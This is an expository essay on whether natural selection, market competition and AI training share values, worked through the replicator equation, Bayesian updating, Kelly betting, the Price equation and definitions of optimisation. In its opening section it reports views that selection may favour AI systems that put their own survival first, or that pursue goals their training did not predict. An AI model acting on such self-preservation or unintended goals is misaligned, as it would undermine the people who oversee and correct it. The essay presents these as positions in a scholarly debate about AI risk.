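# Whether evolution, markets and AI agents have values that can be compared, and what their pressure does to human values

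## Evolution, markets and AI as optimising systems

Natural selection, market competition and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models all search among alternatives and keep some of them. Natural selection sorts inherited traits, market competition sorts firms and their ways of doing business, and training adjusts the numbers inside a model. Each is an optimising system, meaning a process or agent that makes some outcomes far more likely than they would be by chance, from many different starting points. If the atoms of a swallow were shuffled at random, they would almost never form anything that flies, and a model with random numbers would almost never translate Japanese.

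People who write about the future of AI often reason from one of these processes to another, mostly to predict what later AI systems will want. Since those systems do not exist yet, they look at how long competition has shaped animals, people and companies.

People who use evolution to predict how AI will behave reach conflicting conclusions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that natural selection will favour AI systems that put their own survival first, unless people program them correctly. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote him in *The Selfish Machine?*. They also cite Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who in 2019 saw no reason to expect a human-like drive for dominance in machines that natural selection did not produce. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,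 argues by analogy with human evolution, as Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans ended up liking ice cream and sex with contraception, which would have been very hard to predict. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the argument as implying that training an AI does not let anyone predict what it will want long afterwards. Beren Millidge was more hopeful in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* of December 2025. He argued that harsh competition also produced friendship and kindness, so a society of competing AIs might arrive at something similar.

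All of these people start from much the same biology, but they disagree about what corresponds to natural selection in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is the training of a model, Sutskever and Millidge think it is competition among existing AI systems, and Zador and LeCun see no counterpart. To judge any of these inferences, we need to know what varies in each process, what survives, and what the selection criterion is, meaning whatever determines which variants spread.

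### What varies and what survives

In natural selection, organisms vary in their genes, and with them in their bodies and behaviour. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for it, which are that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents in those respects. These conditions describe the whole repeating cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls this usage "capacious", to distinguish it from a narrower one in which selection is only one contributor to the cycle. The selection criterion is fitness, the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves. A hare killed by lightning before it breeds may have been as fit as its sister, because fitness depends on the expected number of offspring rather than the actual number. Philosophers call this the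 propensity interpretation of fitness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses at length. Lewontin's conditions don't mention DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that biologists worked out DNA's role in inheritance only decades after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and that the theory did well enough without it. People are tempted to apply the theory to other fields because it doesn't depend on DNA.

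Market competition selects for profit among firms, which differ in their products, prices and methods, and among traders, who differ in their strategies. A firm that keeps losing money eventually closes, while a profitable one can grow, and rivals copy what it does. This copying makes inheritance looser in markets than in biology, because a design can spread to a competitor without a parent or offspring in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which gave up Internet Explorer and moved to a browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. The comparison with natural selection hardly covers trade, however. In an early forum thread, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, one participant objected that evolutionary theory deals with things that replicate, whereas economics deals with agents that trade. Traders have preferences and budgets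 before any selection begins, and their bargaining sets prices. The objection is right about trade, but markets still select firms by profit, and most arguments about AI rely on that selection.

AI training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large language models, which produce text, have billions or trillions of them. Training starts from random values and uses a loss as its selection criterion, a number that is higher the further the model's output is from the desired one. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.25, a common formula (the negative natural logarithm) gives a loss of about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Gradient descent then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Later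 stages of training often use a different selection criterion, a reward, which is a score used to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others.

The word "selection" describes gradient descent less well than it describes evolution or markets, because gradient descent has no population of rival models in which some die out. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting values as the variation and gradient descent as the force that amplifies the useful patterns among them, but notes that nothing regenerates the variation afterwards. The resemblance is closer when a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares, who rely on the comparison as much as anyone, write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a companion page to their book, that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters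 until the outward behaviour is right. They also advise care with biological analogies, because the two processes make these adjustments so differently.

Once training stops or pauses, people put the model to use. An AI agent is a trained model with instructions and usually some tools, set up to take a series of actions towards a task. The agent is easy to confuse with the training that made it. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes the two using the example of an AI that plays Pac-Man. An inner algorithm takes the screen as input and outputs moves, while an outer algorithm, which never plays Pac-Man itself, edits the inner one so that it tends to improve. The essay matches the inner algorithm to the human brain and the outer one to evolution by natural selection.

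### Process and product

The Pac-Man case illustrates a distinction that applies to all three systems, between the process that selects (natural selection, market competition or training) and the product it leaves behind, such as an organism, a firm or a trained model. A statement can be true of one and false of the other, and people most often confuse the two when they talk about "values".

In the sense that matters for AI, a system's values are a stable ranking of outcomes that guides what it does across situations. Whether a given system has values in this sense is an open question. The phrase "the values of evolution" could mean the selection criterion. Evolution "values" offspring in the sense that variants with more offspring become more common, which would be true even if no creature cared about offspring.

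The phrase could also mean a goal of natural selection as a whole. Boudry and Friederich reject the idea of such a goal as outdated. They find it in many older predictions that machines would succeed humans. In those predictions, natural selection was driving life towards ever greater complexity and intelligence, and machines were the obvious next step.

Evolution's values could also mean the goals of the organisms, such as food, safety and the company of friends. These goals need not match the criterion of fitness. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the parasite's next host. The fluke does not intend to maximise its fitness, but it behaves as though it did.

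Markets and AI training allow the same choice of meanings:

| Process | Selection criterion | Goal people ascribe to the whole process | Products, and what they may aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Fitness | Progress towards complexity or intelligence | Organisms: food, mates, company |
| Market competition | Profit | A good distribution of resources | Firms: growth, market share, a founder's pet project |
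| AI training | Loss or reward | What the developers want from the model | Trained models and agents: the tasks they have learned to pursue, if they pursue anything |

Unlike natural selection, AI training uses a criterion that people choose for a purpose. A developer who wants helpful answers may reward answers that human raters like. The raters' approval is then a measurable proxy for helpfulness, but raters can like answers that aren't helpful. The purpose is the developer's, and neither gradient descent nor the finished model necessarily has that purpose too. Inferring one column of the table from another therefore requires an argument. For example, natural selection favours reproduction, but the popularity of contraception shows that evolved creatures don't necessarily value it.

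An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the columns can differ. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty AI agents that all ran on the same trained model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable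 survivors. Nobody told the agents the payment rule, and they got no feedback and had no memory.

In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market with a charge per token, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. An agent using 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth, so prompts that led to short answers took over, and a model that writes out less of its working gets more sums wrong. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it makes the rewording of prompts an unlikely cause of the fall in accuracy in the token market.

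The token market "valued" low cost in the sense that this was its criterion for selection. None of its agents aimed to save money, since none knew that writing cost any, and nobody involved, human or machine, wanted wrong sums. Anthropic's training had produced the model, which stayed the same while the market selected among prompts, so a study of the model alone would have missed the whole effect. The demonstration was small, and the researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and length of working go together. It shows that this kind of selection can happen among AI agents, but not how often it will happen outside a laboratory.

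### The prisoner's dilemma

In that market each agent's earnings depended on its own answers alone. Often what pays for one competitor depends on what the others do, and the usual model of this is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the customary payoffs, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

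| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Take two shops that both close on Sundays and earn 3 each. If one of them opens, it draws customers from the other and earns 5, while the other gets 0. If both open, they share the old custom over seven days instead of six, pay more in wages, and earn 1 each. Whatever the other shop does, opening pays better: 5 against 3 if the other stays closed, 1 against 0 if it opens. So both open, and both end up with 1 where they could have had 3. Rivalry that leaves every participant worse off than an arrangement all of them would prefer is negative-sum competition. (The payoffs here are still above zero. The loss is relative to what the shops could have had.)

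The reasoning holds for a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once. Millidge makes the standard point that one should always defect in such a game, but that cooperation can be the better strategy when players meet repeatedly.

This result doesn't require anyone to reason. The payoffs could be numbers of offspring, and the players could be animals that inherit their move from a parent and meet at random. In a population that is half cooperators and half defectors, a cooperator leaves 1.5 young on average and a defector leaves 3. Defectors spread until only they remain, and animals then leave an average of 1 young, compared with 3 when every animal cooperates. Selection by number of offspring has produced a population with fewer offspring, which counts against treating the selection criterion as the goal of the whole process.

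### How the comparison entered writing on AI

In 1863, four years after the *Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler speculated that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In writing on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), the forum thread on markets was an early attempt to decide which processes count as optimisation, and Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" turned traps like the prisoner's dilemma into a general worry about the survival of human values. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values* (2022) proposed studying values and optimisers as a single interacting system. Hendrycks's 2023 paper made natural selection central to the discussion, and *The Selfish Machine?* was a reply to it. A separate dispute, over human evolution as a guide to AI training, involves Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the book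 by Yudkowsky and Soares, and *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* appeared in April 2026, as did *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in the journal PNAS. Boudry answered *Evolvable AI* some months later in *What Does AI Want?* The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues followed in October, and the November draft by Lo and Zhao (2026), *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares natural selection with AI systems that direct their own improvement.

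## The arithmetic that selection, betting markets and learning share

When animals inherit their move in the prisoner's dilemma, defectors spread because they leave more young than the average animal does. The general rule for this kind of change is the replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

A type with twice the average fitness doubles its share in one generation, and a type with average fitness keeps its share. Dividing each type's fitness by the average makes the new shares add up to 1.

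Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, has the same form. Someone starts with a probability, called the prior, for each of several hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The revised probability, or posterior, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the average likelihood. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the two rules term by term. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the match independently.

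### One calculation, three readings

Multiplying the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.16, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives new shares of 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421.

These could be three types of finch on an island, with the multipliers as their relative fitness. Only the ratios matter, so the new shares would be the same if each finch left 2, 4 or 8 young, depending on its type. The type that starts out rarest becomes the most common after one generation and, if fitness stays the same, makes up 65% of the population after two.

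The same numbers apply to someone with a large bag of beads who doesn't know whether 20%, 40% or 80% of them are red. She gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then draws a red bead. Her new probabilities are 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. The 0.38 is the probability of red she would have given before the draw.

Suppose three bettors hold $50, $30 and $20, and think the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, 40% and 80%. They can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains, or tickets that pay $1 if it doesn't. Each bettor spends all their money, split between the two tickets in proportion to their beliefs. The first puts $10 on rain and $40 on no rain, the second $12 and $18, and the third $16 and $4. The bets total $38 on rain and $62 on no rain, so a rain ticket costs $0.38 and a no-rain ticket costs $0.62. If it rains, the first bettor's $10 buys 26.3 winning tickets, which pay $26.30,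 and the others end up with $31.60 and $42.10. If it stays dry, the third bettor is left with $6.45.

| | Finches | Hypotheses | Bettors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Shares of the population | Prior probabilities | Shares of the money |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | Relative fitness | Likelihood of a red bead | Believed chance of rain |
| 0.38 | Average fitness | Overall chance of a red bead | Price of a rain ticket |
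| 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 | Shares one generation later | Posterior probabilities | Shares of the money after rain |

This way of staking money, called Kelly betting, maximises the long-run growth rate of a bettor's wealth. A bettor who puts everything on the more attractive side maximises the expected profit from each bet, but is almost certain to go broke eventually. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) that in a market of Kelly bettors the price is always the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and that each outcome redistributes the wealth according to Bayes' rule. Their bettors keep some cash and bet on one side only, but finish with the same amount as if they had bet on both sides. The third bettor, for example, would put $13.55 on rain and keep $6.45.

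They also compared the market price with the best bettor's predictions, measuring both by the logarithmic loss used to train language models. Over any number of rounds, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the share of the money that bettor started with. This is because each outcome multiplies a bettor's share by the probability the bettor gave it, divided by the price, and no share can exceed 100%. A share that starts at 20% can grow at most fivefold, so the gap in total loss is at most ln 5, or about 1.61. The limit holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

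In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors with random, fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely followed the proportion of rounds in which the event had happened so far, although no bettor changed their beliefs. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and bettors who put its probability near two thirds held most of the money.

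One limit on the match between selection and Bayes' rule is that fitness can depend on the whole population, whereas a likelihood doesn't depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. For example, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma does well among cooperators and badly among other defectors. Harper therefore treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation, and Shalizi calls it "an extra simple case".

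Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that mutation is the other limit. If a tenth of the third finch type's young mutate into the first type, the shares become 0.305, 0.316 and 0.379 instead of 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. Once the woman with the bag has taken the bead into account, she has no reason to shift a tenth of her confidence in one hypothesis to another. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, also wrote pure selection as Bayesian updating, and Iacovacci credits Akyıldız with finding what mutation corresponds to. Mutation resembles a prediction about something that changes between observations, as if someone might swap the bag between draws.

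### The Price equation

The replicator equation tracks the shares of types, but biologists often want to know how an average changes, such as the average length of a beak. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, found a formula for this. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, presents it, the change in the average of a trait *z* is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

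Here *w* is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1, and Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. The first term, the covariance between fitness and the trait, is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change between parent and offspring, with more weight on parents who have more offspring. It covers everything that happens in transmission.

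Suppose the three types of finch have beaks of 10, 12 and 15 mm. The average is 11.6 mm before selection and 12.74 mm after it, so the selection term is 1.14 mm. Now suppose food is short and every chick's beak ends up 0.5 mm shorter than its parent's. The transmission term is then −0.5 mm, and the average rises by only 0.64 mm. A transmission term of −1.14 mm would cancel the effect of selection.

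Transmission matters even more when people copy each other. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the Price equation to songs that singers learn from one another. The selection term measures whether more influential singers have songs of a particular kind, and the transmission term measures how learners' songs differ from those of the people who influenced them. The same two terms would apply when a firm copies a rival's method and changes it.

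The Price equation is true by definition, which has led some to call it empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He considers the equation useful as a general definition of selection, but thinks predictions need further assumptions about the organisms and their environment. In particular, knowing the two terms for one generation isn't enough to predict them for the next.

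The trait can also be fitness itself. In the finch example, average fitness rises from 0.38 to 0.516, an increase of 0.136. This equals the variance in fitness (0.0516) divided by the average (0.38), a simple case of Fisher's fundamental theorem. This case assumes that each type's fitness stays fixed and that offspring are exact copies. Iacovacci adds a term for mutation, which is usually negative because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. If mutation becomes too frequent, selection can no longer keep the fittest type in the population. The increase therefore depends on conditions, which matters for whether fitness is a maximand, a quantity that natural selection can be shown to increase.

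Iacovacci also proposes comparing selection to an experiment instead of to Bayesian learning. An offspring with a single mutation is like a treated patient, its parent is the untreated control, and the difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation. The argument works best for organisms that reproduce asexually in a stable environment. It is harder to apply when an organism's fitness depends on the traits of others, for the same reason that a drug trial is hard to interpret if treating one patient affects another.

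### Multiplicative weights and sex

Computer scientists have their own version of this arithmetic, the multiplicative-weights algorithm. Suppose someone divides her trust among three advisers, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After each round she multiplies each weight by 1 + *ε* × payoff, where *ε* sets how strongly she reacts, and then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If the payoffs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and *ε* is 0.1, the new weights are 0.491, 0.301 and 0.208. A larger *ε* moves the weights further. As *ε* grows without limit, they approach 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. *Making the most of potential* shows that in this limit the rule becomes exactly the replicator equation.

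The algorithm is attractive because it guarantees a limit on regret, the gap between what she earned and what she would have earned by always following the best single adviser. With a suitably chosen *ε*, her average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, even though she didn't know in advance which adviser was best. The limit on the betting market's loss is the same kind of guarantee.

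Asexual reproduction fits this algorithm with a single player, because offspring inherit a whole combination of genes, and that combination's share of the population grows with its fitness. Sex breaks these combinations up, but Chastain, Livnat and colleagues showed in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014) that, under certain conditions, the standard equations for a sexual population are those of a repeated game between genes, each using multiplicative weights. A gene's variants (alleles) are its available moves, and an allele's frequency is the probability of playing it. All the genes receive the same payoff, which depends on the organism's fitness.

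An allele then spreads according to its average fitness across the alleles it is paired with. Suppose allele A1 gives a fitness of 1.10 with allele B1 of another gene, but 0.90 with B2, while A2 gives 1.03 with either. If B1 and B2 are equally common, A1 averages 1.00 and A2 averages 1.03. A2 therefore becomes more common in the next generation, even though the fittest combination contains A1. This can reverse later if B1 becomes common enough. Without sex, the A1–B1 combination would outgrow the rest. The earlier preprint *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) calls an allele's average performance its mixability, and presents the result as support for the idea that selection under sex favours alleles that work well with many others.

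The proof assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no mutation. It also assumes that alleles of different genes occur independently and that selection is weak, meaning that all fitness values are close to 1. In *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, Meir and Parkes (2015) found that selection can violate the independence assumption by making alleles of different genes occur together. They showed that the correspondence holds without assuming independence or weak selection, so it is more general than its discoverers had claimed.

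The conclusion about what evolution achieves has held up less well. Chastain and colleagues suggested that the process maximises a trade-off between accumulated performance and diversity, which might help explain how genetic variety persists. According to Meir and Parkes, this property follows from the process settling at any resting point, so it isn't a special advantage of sex. *Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues did not show that average fitness rises at every step.

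### Which traders end up with the money

The betting example, which suggests that markets reward accurate beliefs, leaves out spending. Suppose two Kelly bettors bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Ann correctly believes that heads has a 50% chance, and spends 5% of her wealth on herself each round. Bob thinks heads has a 55% chance, but spends only 4%. The bet raises Bob's wealth by 10% relative to Ann's when heads comes up, and lowers it by 10% when tails does. These changes don't quite cancel, so his mistake costs him about 0.5% per round in the long run, while his thrift gains him about 1%. Bob therefore ends up with nearly all the money despite his wrong belief. If he thought heads had a 60% chance, the error would cost him about 2% per round and Ann would win.

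Economists have studied this kind of contest under the name of the market selection hypothesis. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, when all traders save at the same rate, the market favours those who invest to make their wealth grow fastest, as Kelly bettors do. A trader with accurate beliefs can lose out by investing differently, for example because they dislike risk more.

Alvaro Sandroni's result of 2000 was more favourable to accuracy. He let traders choose how much to save, and assumed complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate predictions then survive, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006, showing that in complete markets with a limited total supply of goods, a trader's long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Patience can make up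 for error, as it did for Bob. The same arithmetic applies to anything people spend money on because they value it.

These results rely on accurate traders being able to bet against every mistake. If Bob overestimates the chance of rain, Ann can sell him rain tickets at a price that favours her. An incomplete market may have no such ticket. Suppose both can only buy shares in the same farm, and Bob overestimates its future harvests. He may then save more and buy more shares, and his mistake can make him richer than Ann. Blume and Easley showed that selection for accurate beliefs can fail in this way when markets are incomplete. Since real markets don't offer a bet on every possible future, a trader's survival is weak evidence that their beliefs are accurate.

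### Gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a single model rather than dividing shares among rivals, so the replicator equation doesn't describe it directly. For a single parameter *x* and a loss of (*x* − 3)², the slope at *x* = 1 is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next value is 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, and the one after that is 1.72. Each step uses only the slope at the current value, and the new value replaces the old one.

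A simple form of evolution can nevertheless follow the same path as gradient descent without calculating a slope. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a procedure that makes small random changes to all the parameters of a single neural network. The procedure keeps the changes if they don't increase the loss. If the loss goes up, it keeps them with a probability that falls as the increase gets larger, and otherwise restores the previous parameters.

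Suppose the loss currently rises by 1 for each unit increase in one parameter, *x*, and each mutation moves *x* up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. The network always accepts a downward move. It accepts an upward one with probability e^(−*β* × increase in loss), where *β* sets how strict the test is. With *β* = 10, this probability is about 90.5%, so *x* moves down by an average of 0.000475 per trial. If the slope were twice as steep, the network would accept only about 82% of upward moves, and the average movement would be nearly twice as large. The average movement is therefore nearly proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent.

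Whitelam and colleagues proved this for any number of parameters. For very small mutations drawn from a normal distribution with variance *σ*², the procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2, plus random noise. The noise is large (in the example, a typical step is about twenty times the average movement), so the match with ordinary gradient descent appears only after averaging over many runs from the same starting point. If the procedure accepts only changes that don't increase the loss, the result is a variant of gradient descent in which the average step is the same length however steep the slope is.

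The equivalence is exact only as the mutations become vanishingly small, although it also appeared in simulations with mutations of ordinary size. It applies to a single network that mutates and is tested against its own previous state. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's structure, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. Natural populations fit the result even less well, since their members compete, mate and change each other's environment. Anyone who argues from natural selection to AI training therefore has to show that the argument doesn't depend on those features.

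Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects selection to learning by starting with a population of different parameter settings. He writes the selection term of the Price equation as a slope, which measures how performance changes with the parameters, multiplied by the variation in the population. If the population has no variation in some direction, selection can't move it that way, however steep the slope. As the population's members become more alike, the population approaches a single set of parameters, and the statistical slope becomes the ordinary gradient.

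In that limit hardly any variation is left to set the size of a step, so something else must set it. In natural selection the existing variation determines which directions are open, while the designer of a learning algorithm chooses how far to move in each direction. Frank adds terms for noise and for other influences, such as momentum, and fits Bayesian updating, natural selection and most common training methods into one formula. He describes the formula as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis.

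### What a shared equation leaves open

A process can fit the replicator equation without learning or competing. If three savings accounts earn different interest rates, for example, their shares of the total follow the equation exactly. Iacovacci points out that many systems with proportional growth have this form without being cases of Bayesian inference. Frank's notation shows why the fit is so easy to get. He defines a type's fitness as its new share divided by its old share, which lets the equation describe any change in the shares of existing types.

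A commenter in *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* conceded the same about biology, where people work out fitness from the births and deaths it is supposed to explain. He argued in defence that biologists use the fitness of earlier generations to predict that of the present one, and that this prediction could be wrong. This seems right, but the defence then depends on the prediction. A claim that profit will keep selecting the same kind of firm needs evidence about firms and their customers, which the equation can't supply.

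The equation also doesn't describe where variants come from. A share of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by, so selection alone never introduces anything new. If 60% of the beads are actually red, the woman who considers only 20%, 40% and 80% will become almost certain of 40% after enough draws, because it fits the evidence better than the other two. A market of the three bettors would settle on the same wrong price if rain fell on 60% of days and none of them changed their beliefs. Genetic mutations are roughly random with respect to whether they help, but an entrepreneur usually has some idea of why a new product might sell. Because new variants come from different sources, two processes with identical selection could produce very different things.

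We also can't learn from the arithmetic whether something has goals, or what they are. In the first example, a type of finch, a hypothesis about beads and a bettor all went from a 20% share to 42%, though the finches presumably want food, the bettor wants money, and the hypothesis doesn't want anything.

The objection that trade differs in kind from replication is strongest here, because traders achieve much of what they do before anyone goes out of business. One commenter in the thread mentions the standard theorem that, under very idealised conditions, trade leads to a point where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. No trader has to fail for this to happen. In the betting example too, trade set the price at $0.38 before anyone knew the weather, and selection began only when the rain moved money from one bettor to another.

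Even that second step followed Bayes' rule only because the bettors had chosen Kelly stakes. If each of them bets a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price is still $0.38, but after rain the third bettor has $24.40 instead of $42.10. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market like this and found that money stayed more evenly spread and the price kept fluctuating, with recent outcomes affecting it more than old ones. Unlike a type of finch, which can't decide to take only a fifth of its fitness advantage, bettors can choose smaller stakes, change their beliefs when they see the price, or stop betting.

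## What each system optimises, and where it optimises nothing

To ask what natural selection, markets and AI training each optimise, we need a more exact definition of optimisation that excludes some things. Writers on AI alignment mostly use one of two definitions.

### Two definitions and a bottle cap

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring optimisation by how small a target a process has hit. The target is the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened. Optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that share. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good, and halving 1 twice gives a quarter. An outcome scores 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 is at least as good.

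The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be without any optimisation. Both cause problems, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) and the discussion below it show. Because only the order counts, the second-best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Taking the size of the gaps into account creates another problem, because adding an imaginary catastrophe with no chance of happening then changes the score. One commenter thinks choosing the right baseline is basically the whole problem, and points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley but hard to get in a desert.

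Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without a ranking. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, starting from a guess of 1. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.41421, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin ends at zero, because a negative guess leads the program to −1.41421, so Flint isn't quite right that any starting number will do.

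To apply this definition, we have to decide where the system ends, which configurations are the target, and which disturbances count. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint qualifies, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Colliding billiard balls don't, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies weakly, and more strongly if a robot is there to lift it over barriers. A commenter in *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* would exclude water flowing downhill because its destination is hard to change, whereas a change of environment can redirect natural selection. Flint calls the capacity to be redirected retargetability and treats it as a matter of degree.

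Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) objects to the idea that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without it. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle. If the bottle holds ten molecules, and each would be as likely to be outside as inside without the cap, then all ten being inside is one outcome in 1,024, which counts as 10 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky avoids this result by also requiring that no simpler description do the same job, and the cap can be described more simply as "a rigid object of this shape". Filan accepts that this excludes the cap but is uneasy about the requirement, because someone who can read a program's code may be able to predict what it does without mentioning goals, even if it is an optimiser. He therefore adds the example of his liver, which is hard to describe. Without it he would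 earn no money, but it isn't optimising his bank balance.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water starts and stays inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A molecule that gets out also doesn't come back. For the liver, Flint says that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that there is generally no answer to which part does the optimising. Filan wanted a way to inspect a program and tell, before running it, whether it optimises anything, and Flint's definition doesn't provide one.

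In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan points out that the definitions he had attacked earlier also miss some real optimisers. A thermostat with a spare ready to take over the moment it fails still keeps a room at 20°C, but removing it would not change the temperature, so those definitions don't count it as an optimiser.

### Natural selection

A process can be an optimising system in Flint's sense while making things worse for everyone in it. This happens to the animals that inherit their move in the prisoner's dilemma. Defectors take over, which lowers the average number of young from 3 to 1, and if someone adds cooperators, the population returns to all defectors. On Yudkowsky's measure, the all-defector population scores 0 bits if we rank populations by average number of young, because every other mixture has a higher average, but it gets the highest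 possible score if we rank them by number of defectors.

Biologists have seen this in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes an experiment in which one type of the virus had an advantage while rare, but lowered the population's average fitness once it had taken over.

This seems to contradict Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. The theorem says that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so biologists took this to mean that average fitness can't fall. Decades later, simple models showed that it can, and many biologists concluded that the theorem was wrong. George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the part of the change due to selection in a fixed environment. That "environment" includes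 the other animals and, for any one gene, the other genes in the population.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two parts add up. When half the animals cooperate, a cooperator leaves 1.5 young and a defector 3, so the average is 2.25. One generation later, only a third cooperate. If both types had kept their old fitness, selection would have raised the average by 0.25, to 2.5. That increase equals the variance in fitness (0.5625) divided by the old average. But with fewer cooperators around, a defector now leaves only 2.33 young and a cooperator 1, which lowers the average by 0.61, from 2.5 to 1.89.

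*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) splits the change in the same way for any number of types. Baez notes that the second part disappears only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant. In sexual populations, mating breaks up combinations of genes, so the theorem uses only the variance from adding up the average effects of single genes. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) reports that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness.

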